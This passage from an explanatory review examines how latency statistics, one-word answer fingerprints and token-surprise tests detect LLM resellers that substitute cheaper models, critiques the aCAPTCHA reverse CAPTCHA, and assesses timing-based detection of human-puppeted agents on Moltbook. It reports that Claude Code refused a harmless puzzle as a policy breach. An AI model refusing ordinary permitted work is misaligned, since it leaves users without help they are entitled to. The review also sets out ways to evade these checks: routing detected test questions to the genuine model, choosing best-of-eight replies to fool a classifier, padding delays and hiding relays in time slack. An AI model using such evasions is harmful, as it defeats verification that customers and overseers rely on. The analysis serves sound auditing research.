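| 50% | 1.5 s | 0.46 |
| All | 1.0 s | 0.30 |

The CV is most sensitive when a reseller sends half of the requests to another model. It barely changes when the reseller swaps one request in ten, and it doesn't reveal full substitution. Full substitution does change the mean response time, but a customer would notice only if they knew how fast the genuine model should be through that reseller.

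The next table shows Lin and colleagues' results for gpt-4o at four of the resellers, both from timing the responses and from testing the answers. The study does not name the resellers.

| Service | Answers identified as gpt-4o | CV on mathematics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 98% | 0.63 |
| Reseller A | 47% | 1.10 |
| Reseller B | 62% | 0.68 |
| Reseller C | 93% | 0.92 |
| Reseller D | 88% | 0.25 |

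Reseller A looks suspicious on both measures. B's answers were often wrong for gpt-4o, but its timing was about as steady as the official service's. C's timing was erratic, although its answers nearly always matched. Lin and colleagues published ranges and percentiles for the response times, but no analysis of peaks.

The resellers' timings are also implausibly regular. On the mathematics questions, each reseller's fastest, median, 90th-percentile, 99th-percentile and slowest times are a single multiple of the corresponding official times. The multiple is 2.24 for Reseller A and 0.50 for Reseller D. On the geography questions, three resellers' times match the official ones to a hundredth of a second. Independent measurements would almost never produce these results. Simple scaling doesn't explain them either, because halving every time would leave the coefficient of variation at the official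 0.63, and the published figure for Reseller D is 0.25. Until someone explains the pattern, these timings are weak evidence about the resellers, but the pattern does not by itself cast doubt on the official times.

Lin and colleagues treat latency only as a supporting signal, since server load, network conditions and up to 15 retries can all lengthen a recorded time. They wanted to keep measurements close together to limit changes in the network, but their sampling rules required at least two hours between repeats of the same question to avoid cached results.

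### Checking the bill

A dishonest reseller can also supply the right model but overcharge for it. Lin and colleagues compared what each reseller charged for gpt-4o with its own published prices and token counts. Eight of the ten charged the correct amount, one charged 7.6% too much and another 62.8% too much.

This check assumes that resellers report token counts honestly. Wu and colleagues tested the counts by sending identical requests to the official services. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 extra input tokens per request. For one question to Astra, the official count was 36 tokens and two resellers reported 4,416, of which 4,224 were marked as cached. The extra tokens could come from a long hidden instruction that the reseller added, or from false accounting. At one of the five, the account balance showed that the customer paid for them.

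The reseller may not be the cause of a high input token count. Parikh sent Grok 4.7 a one-line question through OpenRouter and was billed for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Most of the extra tokens came from the cache on every call after the first, so they were probably a fixed block of instructions.

Output tokens are harder to check, because customers of a reasoning model may pay for text they never see. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner found that some leading chat models used 40 to 60 output tokens to give a one-word answer, with no visible reasoning. He could not tell what the other tokens were for.

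All these checks counted tokens, and timing would be a poor substitute in these cases. Servers process cached input quickly, so the surplus that Wu and colleagues found might add hardly any delay. At 20 milliseconds per token, 50 hidden output tokens would take one second, well within the 5.56-second spread in official gpt-4o response times for geography questions.

### Identifying a model by its one-word answers

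Tests based on the content of the answers detect full substitution much better than the CV does. Bruckner's test uses the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. He asked each model 30 times to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 37, 42 and 57.

The full test has ten such tasks, including naming a colour, a city and an animal, in four languages. That makes 40 combinations, which Bruckner calls cells. For each cell, the verifier compares how often the suspect service gives each answer with how often a trusted copy of the model does. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

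JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)] / 2.

P and Q are the two sets of answer frequencies, M is their average, and H measures in bits how unpredictable a set of answers is. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. If one model always says 42 and the other says 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the result is about 0.31. The verifier averages the results over the cells and accepts the service if the average is below a cut-off.

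Bruckner collected about 326,000 replies from 165 models for $34.44. The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 cells, 10.6% with eight cells (which need about 120 one-word replies), and 23.3% with one cell. These figures are for replies collected over the same period, so they do not reflect any changes in a model over several months.

Parikh's test is similar but picks the most likely model from a list. From 40 one-word answers, it identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. The timing classifier of Alhazbi and colleagues was right about 85% of the time with only ten models to choose from. Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, using five multiple-choice questions asked 50 times each. They could clearly separate every substitution from honest service on average, and each audit cost less than five cents.

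Bruckner's study uses response times for one purpose, to check whether resellers were replaying stored replies. A reseller doing this would give the same answer every time, unusually fast. Bruckner found 2,040 cells in which a model always gave the same answer. In 14 of them, the typical response time was less than half the model's usual one, but none of the 14 was close to instant, so he concluded that the services were not replaying stored replies.

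### Occasional substitution

If a reseller swaps the model for only one request in ten, the average over all answers barely changes. *API-TAIL* (Mei et al., 2026) instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The verifier needs a copy of that model, so the test only works for open models.

1. The verifier collects about 200 answers from the reseller and runs each one through its own copy of the model. The copy gives a probability for every token, and the less likely the token, the higher its surprise value.
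2. For each answer, the verifier calculates

   z = Σ(s − h) / √Σσ²,

   where s is the surprise value of a token, h is the value the model would produce on average at that point, and σ² is its variance. An answer with a high z is one the model would rarely write.
3. The verifier adjusts the model's assumed temperature, a setting that controls how varied its wording is, until the z scores add up to about zero. An honest reseller's unusual settings tend to shift all the answers together, and this step removes most of that shift.
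4. The verifier counts the answers whose z is still above 3. It suspects the reseller if there are more than a set number, which was between five and eight out of 200 in the main tests.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 ordinary, honest hosts of two open models, and none failed the test more than 6.9% of the time. They then simulated a dishonest reseller by replacing 10% of the answers with real answers from other models. In 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, the test detected the swap at least 69% of the time.

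An earlier version of the advertised model was the hardest substitute to detect. With short answers, the test caught it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on the host. With longer answers from one host, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes.

Wu and colleagues' simulations also show how much the detection rate depends on the models being compared. The table gives the rate when a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers.

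| Model sold | Substitute | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% |

Even when Luna supplied half of Astra's answers, the test missed the substitution 22% of the time. Wu and colleagues call these rates optimistic because they chose the questions using the same substitute answers they later mixed in. Resellers other than the 9 out of 20 that stood out in their audit may therefore have swapped models too.

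### Honest changes that look like substitution

A reseller may move the same model to a different host, which can completely change its response times. The move affects one-word answers less. When Bruckner compared a model with a reference from another host, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The median distance between answers from two hosts of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.463 for different models. But for 10 of the 34 pairs of hosts he compared, the distance was within the range for different models, possibly because some hosts store the model's weights less precisely to save memory.

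Changed instructions are a bigger problem for these tests. Many services put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the customer's message. Parikh found that the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" lowered identification accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and that giving the assistant a name and a friendly manner lowered it by 9 to 16.

A test that looks for any difference is more easily misled by changes to settings or prompts than one that picks the closest model. Miao and colleagues changed the settings of four models and compared each with its own earlier answers. Even an instruction to answer in lower case made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much less affected, passing at least 69% of the time after minor changes. In Mei and colleagues' study, a host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of tests with short answers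 and 99% with longer ones.

Timing may have an advantage here. A short added instruction should hardly affect the response time unless it makes the answers longer or shorter.

### When one model inherits another's style

Most of these tests begin a new conversation for each question. Tian studied what happens when a reseller switches models partway through a long conversation. The second model receives everything the first wrote and starts to imitate its style.

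A classifier recognised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as a substitute for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97% of cases, but in only 72% after a switch in the middle of a conversation. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Training the classifier on conversations with a switch helped only with substitutes that were in the training data.

Random-number questions still detected the substitutes, but they also wrongly flagged genuine models. Gemma 3 27B most often gave 3 when asked for a random digit in a new conversation, and 7 after a long one. When Tian compared genuine models' answers in long conversations with their answers in new ones, the test wrongly flagged Sonnet 28% of the time and Gemma every time.

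In Tian's solution, called LINEUP, the verifier sends the same conversation to the official model four times at each turn, then ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how much each resembles the advertised model's writing. An honest reseller's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so it comes last one time in five, and a single turn proves little. After four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly failed 5.6% of conversations with honest resellers. The 16 official replies cost about 45 cents for Sonnet.

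The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier trial, Tian collected them two to four days late, and 3 of 24 honest conversations failed the check. Timing baselines also go out of date, and they would have to allow for prefill taking longer as the conversation grows.

### A reseller that recognises the test

A reseller that can spot test questions could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The test answers and response times would then both come from the genuine model.

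Test questions may be easy to spot. Tian trained a simple classifier that recognised 98% of common test questions while mistaking only 1% of real customers' requests for tests. Bruckner argues that a verifier can reword an everyday question such as "name a random colour" in endless ways, but he has not tested whether rewording changes the answers. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, which is also untested.

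LINEUP avoids the problem by using the customer's ordinary conversation. A reseller that knew the scoring method could still generate several replies with the cheap model and send the one that looked most genuine. In Tian's tests on models run locally, choosing the best of eight replies reduced detection from 90% to 78%. It also multiplied the cost of the cheap model's output by eight, which would use up much of the saving.

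Timing does not need special questions either, but a reseller with a faster substitute can still delay its replies to match the genuine model.

*Trust from afar* proposes that each answer come with a mathematical proof of which model produced it. Switching models during a test would then no longer help a reseller.

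## A timed entrance test for AI agents

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website sets to keep programs out. Several developers have used the difference in speed between language models and unaided humans to build reverse CAPTCHAs, which are meant to let AI agents in and keep people out. The most detailed published analysis of one is *aCAPTCHA*, which Xu, Li and four colleagues released in March 2026.

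### Puzzles that a script can solve

A service for agents may want to exclude ordinary scripts as well as people, because a script that follows fixed rules can open thousands of free accounts. Early reverse CAPTCHAs did little to stop scripts. *aCAPTCHA* reviews five of them:

| Test | What the visitor has to do |
|---|---|
| MoltCaptcha | Write a text with a set number of characters and a set total of character codes |
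| ClawCha | Calculate hashes and decode text |
| HumanProof | List prime numbers and return structured data |
| Agent Captcha | Follow written instructions for manipulating bytes |
| CaptchAI | Find an input whose hash meets a target |

The researchers say a ten-line script could solve any of these puzzles. They report no tests of such scripts, but most of the tasks are fixed calculations, so the claim is plausible. CaptchAI allows 200 milliseconds by default, far too little time for anyone to answer by hand. Its author, solwater, says it enforces only speed and does not verify whether a human or an AI is answering.

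ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for agents, advises users to treat MoltCaptcha's results as playful or advisory and not as proof of identity. *moltbook-verify* reports that a fixed script passed about 70% of the puzzles on Moltbook and that people can solve them in seconds.

### The three capabilities

*aCAPTCHA* defines an agent by three capabilities that a verifier can test from outside. Action means doing things in an environment, such as sending web requests. Reasoning means understanding a text and drawing conclusions from it. Memory means keeping information from one round to the next.

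| Client | Action | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary script | Yes | No | Yes |
| Script that only forwards text to a language model | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unaided human | Too slow | Too slow | Too slow |

People have all three capabilities, so only a time limit can exclude them. The test therefore depends on the condition

T_agent ≪ τ ≪ T_human,

where τ is the time limit and ≪ means "much less than". The limit has to be far above the time an agent needs, so that slower agents can pass, and far below the time a person needs.

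### Three linked rounds

A session works as follows:

1. The server sends a dense technical report and a question about it. The client works out a short answer and sends it back.
2. The server sends a second report, which refers to the first indirectly and may overturn its conclusion, along with a new question.
3. The server sends a third report, which draws on both earlier ones, and a final question.

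A wrong or late answer ends the session. Each round depends on the ones before it, so a client cannot hand the three rounds to separate helpers.

In a published example, a laboratory report describes five enzymes that gave unusual readings. Four of the deviations disappeared or had an innocent explanation, and an early note names the wrong enzyme. The question is which enzyme's deviation lasted, and the answer is PFK1. A later report could mention "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous" without naming it, so the client would have to remember the answer.

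The example is easier than the designers intended. Their rules call for synonyms so that a script cannot find the answer by searching for keywords. But the question and the sentence about PFK1 both contain "deviation" and "independent", as well as forms of "persist" and "replicate", so a keyword search or a person skimming the report might find the answer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the prototype's reports in 20 sets of three. Each report has three questions, which allows 20 × 3³ = 540 different sessions. Those sessions draw on only 180 questions, so a real service would need many more. The researchers say operators should retire any set that becomes public.

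### Allowing for network delay

The server subtracts an estimate of network delay from each response time:

effective time = measured time − round-trip time.

The test estimates the round-trip time from the handshake that opens the connection. The researchers chose the handshake because the operating system handles it, which makes it harder for a client's program to exaggerate the delay and gain extra time. However, their published procedure measures the time from when the server accepts the connection to when the first request arrives, which the client's program can affect. A two-minute limit on the whole session caps the extra time a client could gain by cheating.

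The correction hardly matters for an honest client. Even between Ohio and Paris, the median handshake time reported by Ramesh and colleagues was only about 1% of the time the agent in the trial typically needed to answer.

### The trial

The researchers tested one agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, in 20 sessions with a limit of 15 seconds per round. The introduction to *aCAPTCHA* mentions several language models, but the results cover only this one. The researchers gave the agent a description of the task and the server's address, but no special software. The median effective time was 7.1 seconds per round, and in 18 of the 20 sessions every answer arrived within the limit.

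That 90% success rate counts only late sessions as failures, but wrong answers also ended some sessions early. Twenty full sessions would have had 60 rounds, but only 47 took place. A session that stops early loses at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions must have stopped before the third round, and at most 13 of the 20 (65%) passed the whole test. Only two sessions went over the time limit, so most of these failures must have come from wrong answers. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that the agent completes the test "reliably".

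### How long a person would take

No human took the test. The researchers instead estimated human times from published averages: reading at 5 tokens a second (238 words a minute), 0.35 seconds for a decision, and typing at 0.9 tokens a second (40 words a minute). For a report of average length, 682 tokens, and an answer of 10 tokens, this gives

682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 136.4 + 0.35 + 11.1 ≈ 148 seconds per round.

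Three rounds would take 444 seconds, or more than seven minutes. The agent's median time was about 21 times shorter.

The 148-second figure is for an average reader and an average report, though *aCAPTCHA* calls it a strict lower bound because it leaves out time for thinking or rereading. The same formula gives about 82 seconds for the shortest report, and a fast reader or a good skimmer could beat that. The 15-second limit still looks safe against anyone who reads every word, since finishing even the shortest report in that time would mean reading over 1,000 words a minute.

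The researchers also simulated 500 human attempts, with a median of about 250 seconds and a minimum of about 80. They calculated that any limit between 16 and 89 seconds would admit over 95% of agent sessions, judged on time alone, and under 5% of human attempts. Their own 15-second limit is just below that range. The simulation adds little evidence about people, because its human times come from similar assumptions about reading and typing.

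The gap in response time between humans and machines also depends on the task. In *VIPER Strike* (2026), ten people averaged 6.6 to 7.8 seconds on ordinary picture CAPTCHAs from four services, about as long as Claude Code took to answer one round. Most people would pass a test like that with a 15-second limit.

Xu and Li later compared the browsing behaviour of twelve people, bots and agents, and their classifiers were right 95.8% of the time on average. But there appears to be no published trial of people attempting aCAPTCHA itself.

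### The soundness theorem

*aCAPTCHA* includes a theorem that a client lacking any of the three capabilities will rarely pass the test. The proof assumes that such a client solves the puzzle in time with probability at most ε, and concludes that it passes with probability at most ε. Since passing means solving the puzzle in time, the theorem restates its assumption. The researchers did not estimate ε or run any scripts against the test.

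By contrast, the proof for Hancke and Kuhn's protocol uses assumptions about cryptography and the speed of light to derive a new result, a limit on a cheat's chance of success.

Under a second theorem, a genuine agent will pass with high probability, apart from failures that the researchers leave to be measured by experiment. In their trial, at least 35% of sessions failed.

### Who can still pass

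*aCAPTCHA* accepts in its threat model that the test cannot exclude a client that shows all three capabilities in time. Such a client could be a hostile agent, a forwarding script with added tools, or a person with enough software to keep up. All of them count as agents under the definition.

The only action this version of the test requires of a client is sending web requests, which any program must do to take the test, so it probably wouldn't exclude any working forwarding script. An operator could use such a script to relay each question to another company's model and pass, and the result would not show which model had answered.

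The researchers' own figures suggest that a person could approve or reject each of the model's answers in time, contrary to their claim that human help at any stage would make the answer late. Reading a ten-token answer takes 2 seconds at the reading speed they use, and deciding whether to send it takes 0.35 seconds. These steps would bring the median time to about 9.5 seconds, well within the limit. The test also cannot detect puppeting after the client is admitted.

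### Room for a relay

At the median, the agent finished in 7.1 seconds, 7.9 seconds before the 15-second limit. A signal takes about 0.2 seconds to travel through 20,000 kilometres of fibre, roughly halfway round the world, and back, so it could make that round trip 39 times in the remaining time. By the formula for hideable distance, 7.9 seconds would hide a relay about 790,000 kilometres long.

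The true slack is larger, because some honest replies are faster than the median. An operator could also relay the question to a faster model. The eight models in Xu and Li's reading test had median times of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, on texts typically longer than aCAPTCHA's reports. If they answered aCAPTCHA as quickly, the slowest model's typical answer would have 8.9 seconds to spare.

A tighter limit would not solve this. A limit of 7.1 seconds would reject about half of the genuine agent's answers and still leave the fastest of those eight models 5.7 seconds to spare. *aCAPTCHA* predicts that its test will become more reliable as models speed up and people do not. That is reasonable for excluding people, but faster models also give a relay more time unless the verifier keeps lowering the limit.

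Other tests leave even more time to spare. *BOTCHA*, a guestbook for AI agents only, allows 30 seconds, and two agents that signed it took about 11 and 12 seconds.

### Reverse CAPTCHAs in use

Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried a reverse CAPTCHA for sign-ups to stop scripts from collecting free access keys. According to Secilmis's *Prove You Are a Robot*, the agent had to solve a mathematics problem before it expired. The problem was garbled with stray symbols, mixed capitals, and numbers in a randomly chosen language. The test's developer, lukasec, wrote in *Prove you are a robot*, a discussion on the Hacker News forum, that a human using an agent was fine.

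Users in the discussion reported that the test could reject AI agents and admit humans. Claude Code refused one puzzle as an apparent breach of its usage policy, and Gemma 4 went into an endless loop. One person translated a puzzle with Chinese numerals by hand and solved it, with a correction from an agent. Another asked what would stop someone from writing a script to call a language model a thousand times. Browser Use retired the test in August 2026 and now advises most users to create an access key themselves and give it to their agent.

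The work-management company monday.com launched a similar test, HATCHA, on 11 March 2026. Law (2026) reports in *monday.com Opens Its Platform to AI Agents* that an agent can pass the test, create a workspace and get an access key in under a minute. The company says in *Using external agents on monday* that it welcomes agents, not bots, but one of HATCHA's puzzle types is multiplication, which a script can do just as well.

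The same problem affects imrobot, a program that Pechnicki offers as a working version of the idea in *Academics Just Formalized "Reverse CAPTCHAs"*, a direct response to aCAPTCHA. The program has the client apply a series of fixed operations to a string of characters, such as reversing it and calculating a hash. It supplies those operations in a format that programs can easily read, so a script could pass. *agentproof* makes a more modest claim, that a client can work out the question in a deliberately garbled text. It also lets developers run its puzzles against programs that do not use a language model, which would have been useful in the aCAPTCHA trial.

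## Regular posting times and human control on Moltbook

Entrance tests such as aCAPTCHA cannot detect puppeting, so researchers have looked for signs of it in when agents post. Their main source is Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People can read the site, but its rules let them post only through an agent. It grew from 149 agents to 27,269 within nine days, according to *Agents in the Wild* by Zhang, Mei and colleagues. Meta bought the site in March.

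Agents on the site soon appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare humanity obsolete. The posts made international news, but it was unclear who had written them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) sets out the reasons for doubt. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone, and the news site 404 Media found that people could use this flaw to post as any agent. About 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 agents each. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes spam campaigns that posted through agent accounts, at a peak of about 5,000 posts in a minute.

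### The heartbeat

Moltbook's agents typically ran on OpenClaw, a free program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour in some set-ups. Moltbook at first instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit, the agent read recent posts, decided whether to write something, and stopped until the next heartbeat.

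Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person might prompt it at any time. To measure this, Li took the intervals between an agent's posts and calculated their coefficient of variation (CV), the statistic that Lin and colleagues applied to resellers' response times. Two invented agents show the difference:

| Agent | Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | CV |
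|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1, 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Irregular | 0.2, 9.0, 0.5, 10.0, 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.13 |

Both agents posted six times in 20 hours, so their average rates are identical.

Li called an author autonomous if the CV was below 0.5 and human-influenced if it was above 1.0, and left those in between unclassified. Li calculated the CV from posts but not comments, because agents can reply to a mention without waiting for a heartbeat.

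### What Li found

The latest version of the study, dated 12 February, covers 226,938 posts over 14 days. An earlier version from 7 February covered ten days.

| | CV | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1.0 | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | Above 1.0 | 36.8% | 54.8% |
| Authors classified | | 7,807 | 9,838 |

The autonomous share fell by 11 percentage points between the two versions. Li reports that the longer period lowered it by 4.7 points and that newly arrived authors raised it by 4.6, so these effects almost cancel out. Most of the fall probably comes from raising the minimum number of posts needed to classify an author from three to five. Three posts give only two intervals, and even if an author posted at random times, those intervals would be similar enough to count as autonomous between a third and a half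 of the time.

The percentages also leave out most of the site, because 82% of the 55,932 authors in the latest version had posted too rarely to classify. Li classified 1,510 authors (2.7% of the total) as autonomous and 5,387 (9.6%) as human-influenced.

### The outage as a natural experiment

Li acknowledges having no agents known to be under human control or free of it, so the paper checks whether timing agreed with other signs of human involvement. In the first version of the paper, it agreed weakly. Agents with irregular timing wrote more promotional posts and were more likely to have an owner whose X account had no followers. In the latest version, timing had no meaningful association with either post content or owner type. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both. Li concludes that the signals measure different things and relies mainly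 on evidence from an outage.

After Wiz's discovery, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, according to Li, and restarted on 3 February. The site had cancelled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li takes this to mean that agents under human control came back first.

Li compares the 87.7% with 36.9% for all authors, which comes from the first version of the study. In the latest version, the overall share is 54.8%, which reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

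The latest version also contains a second account of the restart. Li reports that 47.9% of authors were autonomous between 3 and 6 February, up from 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February. Li's explanation is that heartbeat agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed posting before people did.

Both percentages can be right, because one covers six hours and the other four days, and irregular authors could have dominated at first before regular ones arrived. But the two explanations contradict each other about whether people or heartbeat agents returned first. If the site had cancelled every token, heartbeat agents would also have needed a person to reconnect them. Li counts both results in favour of the method, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

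The outage itself also makes regular agents look irregular. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for the whole 14 days, apart from one 44-hour gap. It would have 73 intervals of four hours and one of 44, which gives a CV of 1.02, and Li would class it as human-influenced. The published method discards intervals of less than a second, but the paper does not mention discarding the outage. Any author who posted both before the outage and soon after it would have this gap, so one would expect part of the high share of irregular timing among early returners even if no people were involved.

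The dates are also unreliable. The start and end times in the latest version, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are nearly 68 hours apart. A passage in the first version puts the start on 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. But people or agents were apparently posting during both periods. Li's data include 101 comments from four accounts on 2 February. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a study of what Moltbook's agents wrote about themselves, quotes a post from the same day. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. If the site was partly working, some accounts could have returned before the six hours that followed the restart.

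### Six viral themes

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each one, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing keywords for the theme, looked up its author's posting times, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
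| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (CV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

The abstract says that four of the six themes came from accounts with irregular timing, but the detailed results support this for only three. The fourth, hostility to humans, counts as human-made because it became much rarer after the outage, when owners had to reconnect their agents.

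That inference is weak. Talk of "my human" fell the second most, and Li attributes this to a disruption to the site's own suggestions, which had encouraged agents to describe how they had helped their humans. The site's population was also changing quickly, with more than 37,000 agents posting for the first time in the last few days of the study. Promotional posts rose from 20% to 28% of the total soon after the restart, which would shrink the share of other subjects even if the agents writing about them carried on as before.

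The keywords are also broad, with "awareness" and "existence" among those for consciousness, and the first author to use such a word did not necessarily start the trend. Li's finding that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account is still useful, but it could easily be chance, because only four authors could be classified. If 15.3% of authors on the site are autonomous, four picked at random would include none about half the time.

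### Automated agents with irregular timing

Lewis accepts that regular posting is strong evidence of automation, since hardly anyone would post on the hour, day and night, for a week. Irregular posting is much weaker evidence of a person. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, or try again after reaching a request limit. Its owner may switch off the laptop or run out of paid model use. The agent may also wake on time and decide not to post.

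The last of these is enough to take an agent out of Li's autonomous group. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with probability p, and each decision is independent of the others, then

CV = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CV of 0.71, which Li would call unclear. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous.

Moltbook also changed the heartbeat during Li's study. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the site's instructions and found that the interval went from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. If an agent posted at every heartbeat from five days before the change until five days after, its CV would be 1.24. That would put it in the human-influenced group even though it had followed its instructions exactly.

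Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic but reached almost the opposite conclusion from Li. Of the 100 busiest agents still active in March, 99 had irregular timing. The researchers judged these agents to be automated because the typical gap between actions was under four minutes and often under one. The busiest agent had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The two studies are not directly comparable, since Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and Li did not. But a program that works in bursts and then goes quiet will have a high CV. Variability also differed between agents in *Whose Agent Are You?*, where ChatGPT's browsing agent had the most variable gaps between web requests.

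Lewis uses such bursts as evidence of automation. An agent called eudaemon_0 posted two comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a millisecond apart. Another, void_watcher, replied to three comments that were about three minutes old. Its three replies were all different and appeared within 1.1 seconds, faster than anyone could have typed them.

One of Lewis's examples may be an account that Li thought was human-influenced. Li says the first post on consciousness discussed "error correction" in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and considers it typical of careful human writing. Li does not name the author there, but an agent called Dominus wrote an early post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". Lewis found that on the night of 28 January, a few hours after the post Li describes, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment.

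However, Lewis goes too far in saying that such signatures "rule out human puppeteering". They rule out a person typing each comment, but a person could still have told the agent which comments to answer and what to argue, and the agent would have replied just as fast.

In Li's study, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the first ten days, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running all four with a script. The coordination is persuasive evidence of automation, but it is less certain that only one person was involved, because the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

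### People behind regular agents

A regular schedule does not show that an agent chose what to say. 10a Labs points out that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An owner can therefore decide in advance what the agent will argue and let the heartbeat trigger the posts. Li also accepts that an owner could imitate a heartbeat by prompting an agent at regular intervals.

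Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, found that an agent's personality file strongly affected how it wrote. They ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, all set to wake every 20 minutes. Five of the agents used the same model and differed only in this file. The one designed to explain things averaged 261 words per post or comment, while the one designed to speak rarely averaged nine. An agent told to be contrary used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the agent with the standard file.

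The site's operators can direct agents in the same way. On 14 February, Moltbook added an instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in its main forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%, although part of the fall came from a general drop in activity. A change like this affects what thousands of agents write without anyone prompting them individually, and a test of posting times would not detect this human influence.

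Even in a controlled experiment, the schedule was hard to keep. Waking every 20 minutes would give each agent 504 sessions in a week, but Wilson and colleagues report about 400. Sessions sometimes ran into server problems or the site's request limits, and the researchers restarted them by hand. Unlike Li, they knew exactly how much people had intervened in their agents, but they did not analyse the agents' posting times.
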